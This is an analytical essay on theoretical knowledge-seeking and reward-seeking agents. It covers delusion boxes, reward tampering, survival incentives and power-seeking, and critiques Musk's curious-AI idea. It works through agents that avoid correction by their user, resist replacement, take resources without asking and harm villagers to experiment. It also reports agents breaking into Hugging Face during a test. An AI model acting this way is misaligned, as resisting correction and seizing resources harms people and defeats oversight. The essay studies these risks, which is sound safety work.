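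The method was tested in a toy world with 20 states, ten possible utility functions and four settings of the reward sensor, one of which always showed the maximum reward. An ordinary reward seeker always chose that setting. For most parameter values, the restricted agent's permitted actions left the sensor intact.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is intact. In the experiment, two states known to be free of tampering were enough to construct matching beliefs, but Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this for large or infinite sets of utility functions. The rule also allows tampering that doesn't change the predicted rewards, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral position, where both functions give 0. A more serious problem arises if the pool includes functions that assign value to the displayed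 reward itself. These functions fit any reward, genuine or fake, and an agent that gives them enough weight will have an incentive to tamper.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse another remedy, which they trace to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. It works like the choice of the chess agent that declined to rewrite its own utility function, with the present reward function scoring the whole future:

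ordinary: Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

present-function: Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

where sₜ is the state at a future step t, θₜ is the reward function at that step and θₖ is the present one. Rewriting a later θₜ therefore does not raise the second score.

Whether an agent avoids having its reward function corrected depends on whether it considers how a new function would change its later behaviour. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the function to reward diamonds. An agent that foresees the change in its behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if it would follow its present function forever has no reason to avoid the user, and it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

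This remedy assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The remedy also assumes that the agent cannot learn about the world from the user's reaction to tampering, because an agent that foresees changes in its behaviour might then tamper to gain that information.

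Even when these assumptions hold, the agent may use the delusion box. If its present reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees, fake diamonds will count too. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the method with Hibbard's idea by applying the present reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world.

The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. One network might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained network represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first network would reward the opposite behaviour after retraining. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. A network trained only to predict observations need not represent whether a task is complete if completion never affects those observations.

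### Recent extensions of AIXI

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends AIXI to any continuous utility function, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. The paper proves that an optimal policy always exists for such a function, but there may be none without continuity. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first taking a certain action at step t, and 0 if it never takes it. Waiting one more step is always better, so no choice of t is optimal.

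The paper does not address self-delusion, and a continuous utility function does not prevent it. With suitable discounting, both a reward seeker's utility and a model-based utility can be continuous. Each agent then has an optimal policy, but the reward seeker's may be to use the box forever.

Another recent proposal, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), involves a goal that sounds similar to knowledge. It reinterprets a term in Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own behaviour, as a bonus for empowerment. The paper argues that planning like AIXI's inherently includes a drive to reduce uncertainty.

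Researchers usually measure empowerment by how much information an agent's actions can carry to its later observations. A delusion box is ideal by that measure, because an agent that can choose which of eight observations it will see next has 3 bits of empowerment, the maximum possible with eight observations. KL-KSA would learn nothing from these observations, because it would know each of them in advance. A goal defined in bits of information, with no external reward, can therefore still favour faking observations.

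### Mixing knowledge with reward

Orseau told MIRI that exploration is exploitation for a knowledge seeker, so it never has to choose between learning and pursuing its goal. It does have to choose when a designer adds a reward for useful work.

BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter proposed in 2014, alternates between seeking information and maximizing reward. It estimates how much information it could gain within its planning horizon. If the estimate exceeds a threshold that falls over time, the agent seeks information for a whole planning period. Otherwise, it takes the action that AIXI would take.

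Inq, the agent that Cohen and colleagues designed, decides at random. It considers plans of every length m for gaining information, which they call expeditions. The probability that it follows a given expedition at a given step is

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain}

where η sets the strength of its curiosity. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. If η is 1, a one-step expedition with an expected gain of 0.01 has a 1% chance. However much it promises, a two-step expedition has at most a 1/12 chance at each step, so Inq completes it at most once in 144 attempts. Because Inq's prior has finite entropy, its probability of exploring tends to zero.

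Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal when its horizon is bounded, which can lead it to delude itself. Suppose that a delusion box always gives a reward of 1 per step and honest work never gives more than 0.5. The best policy is to use the box, and Inq can approach that policy's value only by using the box almost all the time. AIXI might avoid the box by accident if it stops exploring too early, but Inq's curiosity will lead it to find the box.

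A designer might instead add a bonus for information, so that the agent's utility at each step is its reward plus λ times the information it expects to gain, in bits. The delusion box gives a reward of 1 and no information, while working without the box gives a reward of 0.5 and some information. The agent prefers to work without the box only while the information bonus exceeds 0.5.

Suppose that the honest work consists of reading the earlier noisy probe, which is right 90% of the time about which of two environments is true. An agent that looks one step ahead values each reading as follows:

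| Reading | Expected information | Value if λ = 1 | Value if λ = 4 | Value of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 bits | 1.03 | 2.62 | 1 |
| Second | 0.21 bits | 0.71 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Third, if the first two agreed | 0.03 bits | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1 |

When λ is 1, the agent takes one reading and then turns to the box. When λ is 4, it takes a second reading and then turns to the box if the two agree.

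A larger bonus only postpones the switch. The agent can expect a total information bonus of at most λH₀, where H₀ is the entropy of its prior, and each honest step earns 0.5 less reward than using the box. If the agent plans over a long life without discounting, any plan with more than 2λH₀ honest steps on average is worse than using the box from the start. In this example, H₀ is 1 bit, so the limit is eight steps when λ is 4. With 1,000 bits to learn and λ at 1,000, it would be two million steps. Rewarding entropy instead would avoid this limit, but the agent could then program the box to supply random symbols along with the maximum reward.

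The calculation also assumes that the box blinds the agent, but Ring and Orseau's box can change the reward and pass everything else through. The agent could then read the probe while showing itself a reward of 1, and collect 1.53 on the first step instead of 1.03. The information bonus then gives it no reason to leave the reward alone, even at the beginning. It might lose only the information about the world contained in the true reward, and it could preserve that by having the box copy the original number into a corner of the picture.

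### Resistance is not the same as having the right goal

The grid world in which the reward function mistakenly rewards the agent for gathering rocks also shows why resistance to self-delusion is not enough. Suppose the agent judges every plan by applying its current reward function to accurate beliefs about where the rocks are. It will not rewrite the function to get a higher score or fill its view with fake rocks. But if it foresees how a correction would change its behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep gathering real rocks, although the user wants diamonds. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

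An agent can also do what its designer wants without being resistant to self-delusion. A reward seeker with no access to its sensors or reward function may gather diamonds reliably, but it would fake them if it gained access. A pure knowledge seeker in the same grid would have no lasting use for fake diamonds, but it would also have no use for real ones once it had learned what pushing them does.

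## Would a knowledge-seeking agent protect itself?

A knowledge-seeking agent gets no utility from existing, but it has to keep functioning to learn. It therefore has a reason to protect itself as long as it expects to learn more. The strength of that reason depends on the agent's utility function and on what happens to its observations when it dies.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

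In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau drop the assumption that nothing can damage the agent. Its code now sits in the inner environment, which can read and change it, although an infinitely fast device outside that environment still runs it. The agent's action has three parts,

a = ⟨d, aᵉ, c′⟩

where d and aᵉ are the box's program and the inner action, as before, and c′ is the code the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation together with c, the code that will actually run next. The value of an action becomes

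v(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

where h′ is the history after a and o, and c(h′) is the action that the new code would take. The agent doesn't assume that it will go on making the best choices. It forecasts what its replacement would do and scores the result by its present utility function. Such an agent is mortal, because a change to its code can leave it unable to pursue its utility.

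For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the original code and 0 otherwise. Their Statement 5 is that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. The deletion works like a negative reward, so Orseau's proof about AIXI also applies to this agent, which never tries action 0 again once it considers this environment probable enough. If action 0 later began to open a shelter from some greater danger, the agent would not find out.

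### Why a reward seeker becomes a survival agent

Statement 6 concerns a reward seeker that has a delusion box and can be replaced by only one other program, the "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same inner action, sets the box to output 0 and keeps itself as the next program. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent's observations can contain both the true reward and the faked one, so using the box doesn't hide anything.

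While its own code is running, the informed reward seeker programs the box to give a reward of 1 at every step. Once the simpleton replaces it, the reward is always 0. The reward seeker's utility is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which makes it equivalent to the survival agent. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

The result depends on what the replacement does. If the simpleton left the box set to a reward of 1, the reward seeker would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to resist. Ring and Orseau describe their case as special, but they think it has broader implications for real agents that can fake their rewards.

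The prediction seeker also comes to resemble a survival agent if replacing it would expose the complex inner environment and so cause prediction errors. But using the box blinds it, so it cannot see threats coming. The goal seeker has the same conflict. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before it uses the box.

### Why a knowledge seeker does not

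Statement 7 is that the informed knowledge-seeking agent "cannot be reduced to a survival agent". Ring and Orseau argue for it with a stand-in, a surprise-seeking agent that gets utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent receives only a predictable 0. Surprise then requires intact code, but intact code does not guarantee surprise, so the two utility functions differ. (The paper prints the two implication arrows the wrong way round for the reasons it gives.)

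Because of the earlier limit on prediction errors, the surprise seeker can be surprised only a limited number of times in a deterministic world, however long it lives. But a survival agent in the same world collects utility at every step.

The stand-in counts surprises, whereas the 2011 agent counts the prior weight it has ruled out, so the argument is indirect. Different utility functions can also lead to the same behaviour. A small example shows that the behaviour can differ too. An information-seeking agent wants to read a code of three binary digits, one per step. After each step there is a 20% chance that someone replaces its program with the simpleton, unless it has spent a step locking the cabinet that holds the program. If it has four steps, locking first gives it 3 bits, while reading straight away gives

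1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 bits

so it locks the cabinet. If it has three steps, locking leaves time for only two digits, so it leaves the cabinet open and reads. A survival agent would lock the cabinet in both cases. Once the information seeker has read the code and has nothing else to learn, it gains nothing from locking the cabinet, however much time is left.

Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the knowledge seeker "somewhat more timorous". An information seeker's caution has a limit, because the rest of its life can't be worth more to it than its remaining uncertainty. An entropy seeker's caution has no such limit in a noisy world. If a screen of static provides the maximum of 3 bits at every step, and the simpleton would see only zeros, then each step with intact code is worth 3 bits and each step without it is worth nothing. The entropy seeker then has almost the same incentives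 as a survival agent because, like the reward seeker with its box, it has found an endless supply of maximum utility.

### Traps

An agent can keep its code and still lose the ability to learn. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau gives the example of an anvil that falls on a robot's body and destroys its sensors and effectors. Even an agent whose program is perfectly safe from damage can predict that it would receive no more information after such an accident.

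Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that their 2013 information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In a trap where every remaining candidate environment predicts the same observation whatever the agent does, the agent expects to gain no information from any future step.

The agent therefore has no reason to choose a dull world just because it could predict it perfectly. A sealed room that gave the maximum reward forever would be ideal for AIXI, but the information seeker would be stuck there with little to learn. A prison cell with a view of an intricate world might suit the information seeker but not AIXI.

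The agent can avoid only the traps that it foresees, and it may enter one to find out whether it is a trap. Suppose that there is a hatch beside the three-digit code. The agent thinks it equally likely that the hatch leads to an empty cupboard or to an inescapable room where every observation is the same. Going through would settle the question, which is worth 1 bit. If the agent has four steps, it can compare

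hatch first: 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 bits

code first: 3 + 1 = 4 bits

The knowledge-seeking agent reads the code and then goes through the hatch. Its preference for knowledge makes it leave the dangerous experiment until last, but not refuse it.

### What death is worth to a universal agent

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, model death as the end of observations. They interpret the shortfall in a universal mixture's probabilities, which can sum to less than 1,

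L = 1 − Σₒ ξ(o | ha)

as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die at the next step. An agent is a rule for turning histories into actions, and if no observation arrives, there is no new history to act on.

Martin and colleagues prove that, for a reward seeker, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value. If the designer subtracts enough from every reward to make them all negative, death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it. Without the possibility of death, the same subtraction would not change the agent's behavior. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism, since an agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it became able to. They acknowledge, however, that a suicidal agent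 would itself be dangerous.

They do not discuss knowledge seekers, but their result implies that the 2011 agent would choose to die if death ended its observations. Its utility, −ρ(h), is always negative, so an action that is certain to kill it, with an expected utility of 0, is better than anything it could achieve by learning. Adding 1 to the utility doesn't change the agent's behavior when another observation is certain to arrive, but when the agent can die, it gives the agent a reason to stay alive. With this change, an agent that has ruled out 99.9% of the prior weight gets at least 0.999 for being alive at its target step and 0 for being dead. Anything more it could learn is worth at most 0.001, so it behaves almost exactly like a survival agent.

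The information seeker has neither problem if it counts only future gains. Death adds nothing to its knowledge and takes nothing away, so the agent loses only what it would have gone on to learn. How death is modelled still matters, however, because the equivalence that Martin and colleagues prove for rewards does not hold for information. Suppose that the hatch leads either to the cupboard or to death. If death is a permanent state that the agent observes, going through the hatch is worth 1 bit, as with the trap. If death is the end of observations, the agent learns something only when it survives, and the hatch is worth

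½ × log₂(1 / ½) = 0.5 bits

Normalising the mixture so that its probabilities sum to 1, as Leike and Hutter describe, would stop the agent from accounting for danger at all. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of ending the world and otherwise reveals which of two equally likely environments the agent is in. The agent would value this action at 1 bit, the same as if it carried no risk.

Survival can also mislead an agent. Suppose that it gives equal weight to an environment that kills it with probability 10% at each step and to an otherwise identical safe one. After 20 steps, its belief in the dangerous environment has fallen to

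0.9²⁰ / (1 + 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.11

and it puts the risk of the next step at about 1%, even if the true risk is still 10%. Only its own death could have been evidence the other way, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on its actual path tends to zero in this way. The proof concerns beliefs, not rewards, so it also holds for an information seeker with the same prior.

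AIXI need not become equally confident that it would survive actions it avoids. If one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps and may keep believing that a jump would kill it. Martin and colleagues describe this as AIXI learning that it will live forever without necessarily learning that it is immortal.

### The price of exploring everything

An agent that insists on settling such questions may not survive. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The outcome for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is similar but slightly milder.

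The assumption, which they call No Heaven, is that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent tries some plan only finitely many times, although situations in which it could try it keep recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves just like the true one until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
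3. The second environment is computable, so the guarantee covers it. The agent's observations are the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never tries the plan again.
4. In the second environment, the best policy is then worth 1 at every such opportunity, while the agent's own policy stays below that by No Heaven. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
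5. The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
6. If one of those plans destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

With ε at 1%, for example, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. It can survive indefinitely only if opportunities to destroy itself eventually stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities. The proof applies to every event that the agent could bring about, so it doesn't depend on how destruction is defined.

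The theorem covers BayesExp and Inq, whose exploration methods are both based on the information seeker's. It does not cover AIXI, which may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable given their result.

### Does the theorem apply to knowledge seekers?

Cohen and colleagues' result does not cover knowledge seekers as stated, because its optimality guarantee concerns reward, which a knowledge seeker ignores. But Orseau proved that the 2011 agent is strongly asymptotically optimal by its own utility in deterministic environments, for a class of horizon functions, and a similar argument works for that agent. Imagine an environment that matches the true one until the agent tries a certain action again, and then returns a different observation. That observation would rule out the true environment's program, which has some fixed weight w. An informed agent in the imagined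 environment would try the action, so an agent that never did would fall short of optimal utility by about w forever, contradicting Orseau's theorem. Wherever the theorem holds, the 2011 agent must therefore try each action again if suitable situations keep recurring, and in a deterministic world a single try of a deadly action is enough to kill it. This extension is not in Cohen and colleagues' paper, and it does not need their No Heaven assumption.

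If the information seeker in a noisy world learns the consequences of actions it hasn't taken, as claimed, it faces a similar pressure. Suppose the hatch is either deadly or harmless, and the agent can find out which only by going through it. The value of the hatch stays at 0.5 bits while the agent studies everything else, but the value of its other experiments dwindles if its prior has finite entropy. An agent that discounts information by 1% for each step of delay will go through the hatch once a safe step offers less than about 0.01 bits.

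The agent can avoid this choice if a safe experiment can help answer the same question. Suppose it can lower cameras through the hatch, and each one fails with probability 0.9 if the hatch is deadly and 0.1 if it is not. After two failures, the agent gives the hatch only a 1.2% chance of being harmless and expects to gain about 0.08 bits by going through. Further cameras could provide up to 0.095 bits in total, because the agent can learn from a camera's destruction but not from its own. After four failures, the expected gain from going through falls to 0.002 bits. With enough time and cameras, the agent never has to go through to satisfy its curiosity.

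The universal prior makes such inferences possible. A program in which the hatch destroys everything is usually shorter than one that makes an exception for the agent, so it starts with more weight. The agent can therefore learn the consequences of an action it never takes, if its candidate programs connect that action to things it can test safely. The environments imagined in the proofs lack this connection because they differ from the true one only after the agent tries the action itself. A camera cannot rule them out, so the agent is protected only by giving them little weight.

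In an online discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader objected that people do well without testing whether the laws of physics will change tomorrow. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. He advised that an agent leave exploration to a person or another trusted entity.

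Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee on this principle. Mentee seeks reward, but hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to gain more information that way. If its horizon is bounded, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designer must be able to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster. A knowledge seeker that explored only in this way would observe the results only of actions its mentor was willing to try. It would have to infer the results of other actions, and if the mentor never opened the hatch, the agent would have to leave it closed.

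## Would a knowledge-seeking agent acquire resources at people's expense?

An agent that wants to keep learning needs to survive, and it also needs instruments, energy, materials and access to places it has not yet seen. People own or occupy many of these, so a knowledge-seeking agent could harm people without wanting to.

### From information to resources

The argument that such an agent would take what it needs has five steps:

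1. The agent ranks plans only by how much it expects to learn from them.
2. Some experiments need resources that the agent doesn't have.
3. With more resources, it could still carry out all its old plans as well as some new ones, so its best plan would be at least as good as before.
4. It therefore acquires a resource whenever the extra information outweighs what it could have learned in the time the acquisition takes.
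5. People are using some of these resources, and the agent's utility doesn't count the harm of taking them.

For example, an agent might learn 1 bit per step if it stays where it is. It could instead spend one step fetching a key, which teaches it nothing, and then learn 2 bits per step in a locked laboratory. Over n steps, it would learn

staying: n bits

fetching the key: 2(n − 1) bits

The two plans are equal over two steps, and the key is better over any longer horizon. Over ten steps, it gives the agent 18 bits instead of 10.

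If someone owns the key, asking for it might take one more step, which would reduce the total from 18 bits to 16. The agent would then take the key without asking, unless the risk were high enough. If there is a probability q that the owner would catch the agent and lock it up with nothing to observe, taking the key yields an expected 18(1 − q) bits. The agent considers ownership only for its effect on how much information it can gain, so it asks only if q is above 1/9, or about 11%.

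Step 3 has an exception. The agent can leave a resource unused but can't always hide having it. People might speak less freely to an agent that controls their power station, and the agent might then learn less than it would have without the power station.

Step 5 depends on the agent having no other goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A pure knowledge seeker has no such values to restrain it, but a real system with a curiosity reward and several other aims might.

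In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). They were not knowledge-seeking agents in the formal sense, and understanding a scorer can also help an agent score well.

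### How much is enough?

Resources often help an agent to get more resources. Suppose that every laboratory contains the key to a better one, that fetching each key takes one step, and that each key doubles the rate of learning. An agent that fetches k keys and then observes for the rest of its n steps learns 2^k · (n − k) bits. With ten steps, it does best to spend eight or nine of them fetching keys. Other limits change the best plan:

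| Limits on the agent | Keys in the best plan | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 8 or 9 | 512 |
| Ten steps, at most 8 bits per observation | 3 | 56 |
| Ten steps, 20 bits to learn in total | Any number from 2 to 9 | 20 |
| Two steps | 0 or 1 | 2 |

The number of different observations the agent can make limits how much information each one can carry, so better instruments stop helping once every observation is as informative as it can be. For a real machine, this limit may be too high to matter. One picture from a camera with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels could in principle carry 8 million bits.

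The entropy of the prior can limit the total information an information seeker can gain. This limit makes the agent indifferent to further keys but gives it no reason to refuse them. Ring and Orseau break ties with a fixed ordering of the actions, which does not depend on who owns the keys. A small risk would break the tie. If each trip for a key had a 1% chance of destroying the agent, an agent with 20 bits to learn would fetch two keys and stop, while an agent with no limit on what it could learn would still fetch eight.

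A knowledge-seeking agent with little left to learn would still take people's resources for a small gain in information, unless taking them also reduced its utility in some way. For example, if it expected to learn 0.001 bits by dismantling a town and nothing by leaving it alone, it would dismantle the town, because nothing in its utility function would offset the gain.

An entropy-seeking agent that can already observe pure random noise has no use for new instruments, but it would still seek whatever it needed to keep the noise source running and to stop people from switching it off.

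The ideal agent also doesn't need computers. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the Earth into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. An ideal knowledge seeker would have no reason to do this, because it has unlimited computing power and a proof wouldn't help it work out which environment it is in. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) suggests that only agents with bounded rationality may want computing power and facts that are hard to compute.

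Any agent that someone could build would be limited in this way. In the earlier example, a program was too slow to finish before the agent had to act. With a computer a thousand times faster, the agent would have learned in time that looking at the inner environment was worth 1 bit. The entropy of the prior doesn't limit how much computing power such an agent would want either, because a limited agent is uncertain about calculations as well as about its environment, and there is always a harder calculation.

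### What the theorems cover

The idea that very different goals lead to the same instrumental goals goes back to Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that even AI systems with harmless goals need careful design to avoid doing harm. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a chess robot that resists being switched off, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources. He argues that more space, time, matter and usable energy would help with almost any goal, and that an agent need not care whom it hurts to get them. The argument applies to seeking knowledge as well as to playing chess, but it is informal.

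Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a formal version of this argument. They divide the universe into regions and define the agent's utility as the sum of the values it assigns to their final states. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in the region where people live. If it can extract at least as many resources there as it uses to extract them, and those resources let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy involves taking them. If the agent does care about the region, but what happens there can change its utility by at most Δu, the same conclusion holds when the utility gained elsewhere is greater than Δu.

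The theorems don't apply directly to an information seeker. The agent in the model already knows what every action will do, so an information seeker in its place would have nothing to learn. The model also requires utility to add up across regions, but information doesn't, since two regions may reveal the same fact. Step 3 of the argument still holds, because adding plans to a set can't make its best member worse, whatever the utility. Δu also plays the same role, and for an information seeker it is the information lost by stripping the region.

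Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently disorders it and yields a unit of energy. It can then spend a unit of energy to flip another bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If there are enough 0s left to flip elsewhere, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. It also alters the regions it does care about, by turning their bits into 1s or burning them.

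In a version of this universe for a knowledge seeker, the people's region might contain ten unknown bits that the agent can read without using energy, while a hundred unknown bits elsewhere each take one unit of energy to read. If the agent leaves the people's region intact, it learns ten bits. If it burns the region without reading it, it can use the energy to learn ten bits elsewhere. If it reads the region first and then burns it, it learns twenty. The agent's ignorance of the region therefore gives it a reason to delay burning it only until it has read all ten bits.

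Some critics reply that resources are so plentiful in space that a powerful agent would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that this would happen only if the agent found the Earth's resources not worth collecting. They consider that implausible, since sunlight alone supplies about 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land. Their answer is strongest for an agent that can always use more energy. A knowledge-seeking agent with little left to learn might not collect those resources.

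Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a world with finitely many states, where each state s has a reward R(s), they define it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the highest value that an agent starting in s can achieve, γ is the discount per step, and E is an average over possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, it would have 9/10.

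The main theorems identify worlds in which, for most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Here "most" means most ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. As Thorstad points out, the claim that agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others is only a conjecture in the paper.

Information gain depends on what the agent already believes, so it can't be defined as a reward on physical states alone. A room might yield 1 bit on the first visit and nothing on the second, though the room hasn't changed. If the state also includes the agent's beliefs, most ways of reassigning the rewards among states would reward something other than learning, such as ending up with particular beliefs whether or not the evidence supports them. A theorem about most reassignments therefore doesn't establish what information gain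 favours. Thorstad makes the same objection about agents in general, because they maximise their own values, not rearrangements of them.

He also proposes a test that separates knowledge from the number of available options. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large sealed network of states in which the agent can move freely but does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. An information seeker that understood Dreamland would learn nothing there, so it would stay out however large the network was.

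*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) covers a broader class of goals. Its agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and can have any utility function over the final outcomes. If each complete history counts as a separate outcome, this includes a knowledge seeker with a finite lifetime. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. We know a knowledge seeker's goal, so we can skip the ranking and directly calculate the information each option would provide, as in the example of the key.

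*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* goes further and argues that curiosity itself leads to power-seeking, even when power brings no extra reward. In its example, an agent prefers a region with many possible actions and partial knowledge to one with fewer actions and less information. But the preferred region offers both more control and more information, so the example can't show which of them attracts the agent. An information seeker would choose a telescope on a fixed mount, which gives it information without control, over a delusion box it already understands, which gives it control without information.

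The paper proves that the difference between the agent's policy and the optimal one shrinks to zero. This doesn't prove that empowerment rises, because empowerment is a separate term in the same equation and need not rise as the difference vanishes. The paper also concerns Self-AIXI, not a knowledge-seeking agent, and reports no experiments. The step-by-step argument about means and ends remains the better reason to expect a knowledge seeker to seek power.

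### Musk's "maximally curious" AI

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make a powerful AI safe. When he launched xAI in July 2023, its website gave its goal as understanding the true nature of the universe, according to Dezeen. Musk said in an online discussion that he wanted its models to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He thought such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity, according to an earlier Fortune report (2023).

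Musk had two reasons for preferring a curious AI to one programmed with morality. Someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and an AI trained to be good might flip into the opposite. Scott Alexander, who quotes Musk's case at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), sympathises with the first concern but sees little evidence for the second. Alexander argues that if goals did flip, a curious AI could also become one that preferred dull moon rocks to interesting cities.

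Musk later put forward three principles for safe AI: truth, curiosity and beauty. AIgazine describes curiosity as a way to direct an AI towards understanding and engaging with humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic, gives his own interpretation in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, writing that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

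Musk has not given a utility function, so his proposal is not the same as Orseau's. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that people usually value truth because it helps them predict things and achieve other goals. But Musk's argument depends on an AI that values knowledge for its own sake. The knowledge-seeking agents are precise models of such an AI, so they can be used to test whether its curiosity would protect people.

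### Would people stay interesting?

The ideal agent has a good reason to preserve things it doesn't yet understand, since destroying them would destroy information. It would avoid burning an unread library, for example, if it could read the books first. People can also answer questions, build instruments and report what they have already discovered, and asking them is often easier than repeating their work. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

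But this protection runs out as the agent learns. Suppose it has ten steps left, and studying a town would yield 5 bits on the first step, then 4, 3, 2, 1 and nothing more. It could also turn the town into a machine that yields 2.5 bits per step from other sources. Its best plan is to study the town for three steps and then convert it, for a total of 12 + 7 × 2.5 = 29.5 bits. If it could instead build the same machine on barren land, but needed an extra step to get there, that plan would yield only 27 bits, so the agent would convert the town to save one step.

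Alexander makes the same point using the example of happy rats. He writes that scientists have built colonies of contented, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then moved on to crueller experiments once they knew. He expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations instead, then lose interest in those too. The ideal knowledge seeker would not need the simulations, since it can already work out what any candidate program would do. It needs people only as evidence about which program is true, and a sufficiently detailed scan might supply all that evidence.

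Musk's argument may not hold even if people never stop surprising the agent. An entropy seeker would get more surprises from static than from people. An information seeker would ignore any human behaviour it had come to regard as random, even if it could never predict exactly what someone would do next. People would have to keep revealing facts it could learn to hold its interest. They might do so for a very long time, particularly if the agent's prior has infinite entropy, but the agent would compare those facts with what it could learn by using people's resources for something else.

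A knowledge-seeking agent may harm people even if it finds them interesting, because it can sometimes learn more by intervening than by watching. Suppose a village has always had water, and the agent considers two theories equally likely. In one, the villagers would share the remaining water if their well closed, and in the other, they would fight over it. The agent can't learn which theory is true by watching the well work, but it would learn 1 bit by closing the well. Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group.

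Some of his other objections apply only to different kinds of curiosity. He describes an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and so empties the solar system to leave nothing to be unsure about. An information seeker would gain no more from this than from a trap in which it could predict everything. He also warns that an AI might replace people with random noise, which is a sound objection to an entropy seeker but not to an information seeker whose candidates allow for chance.

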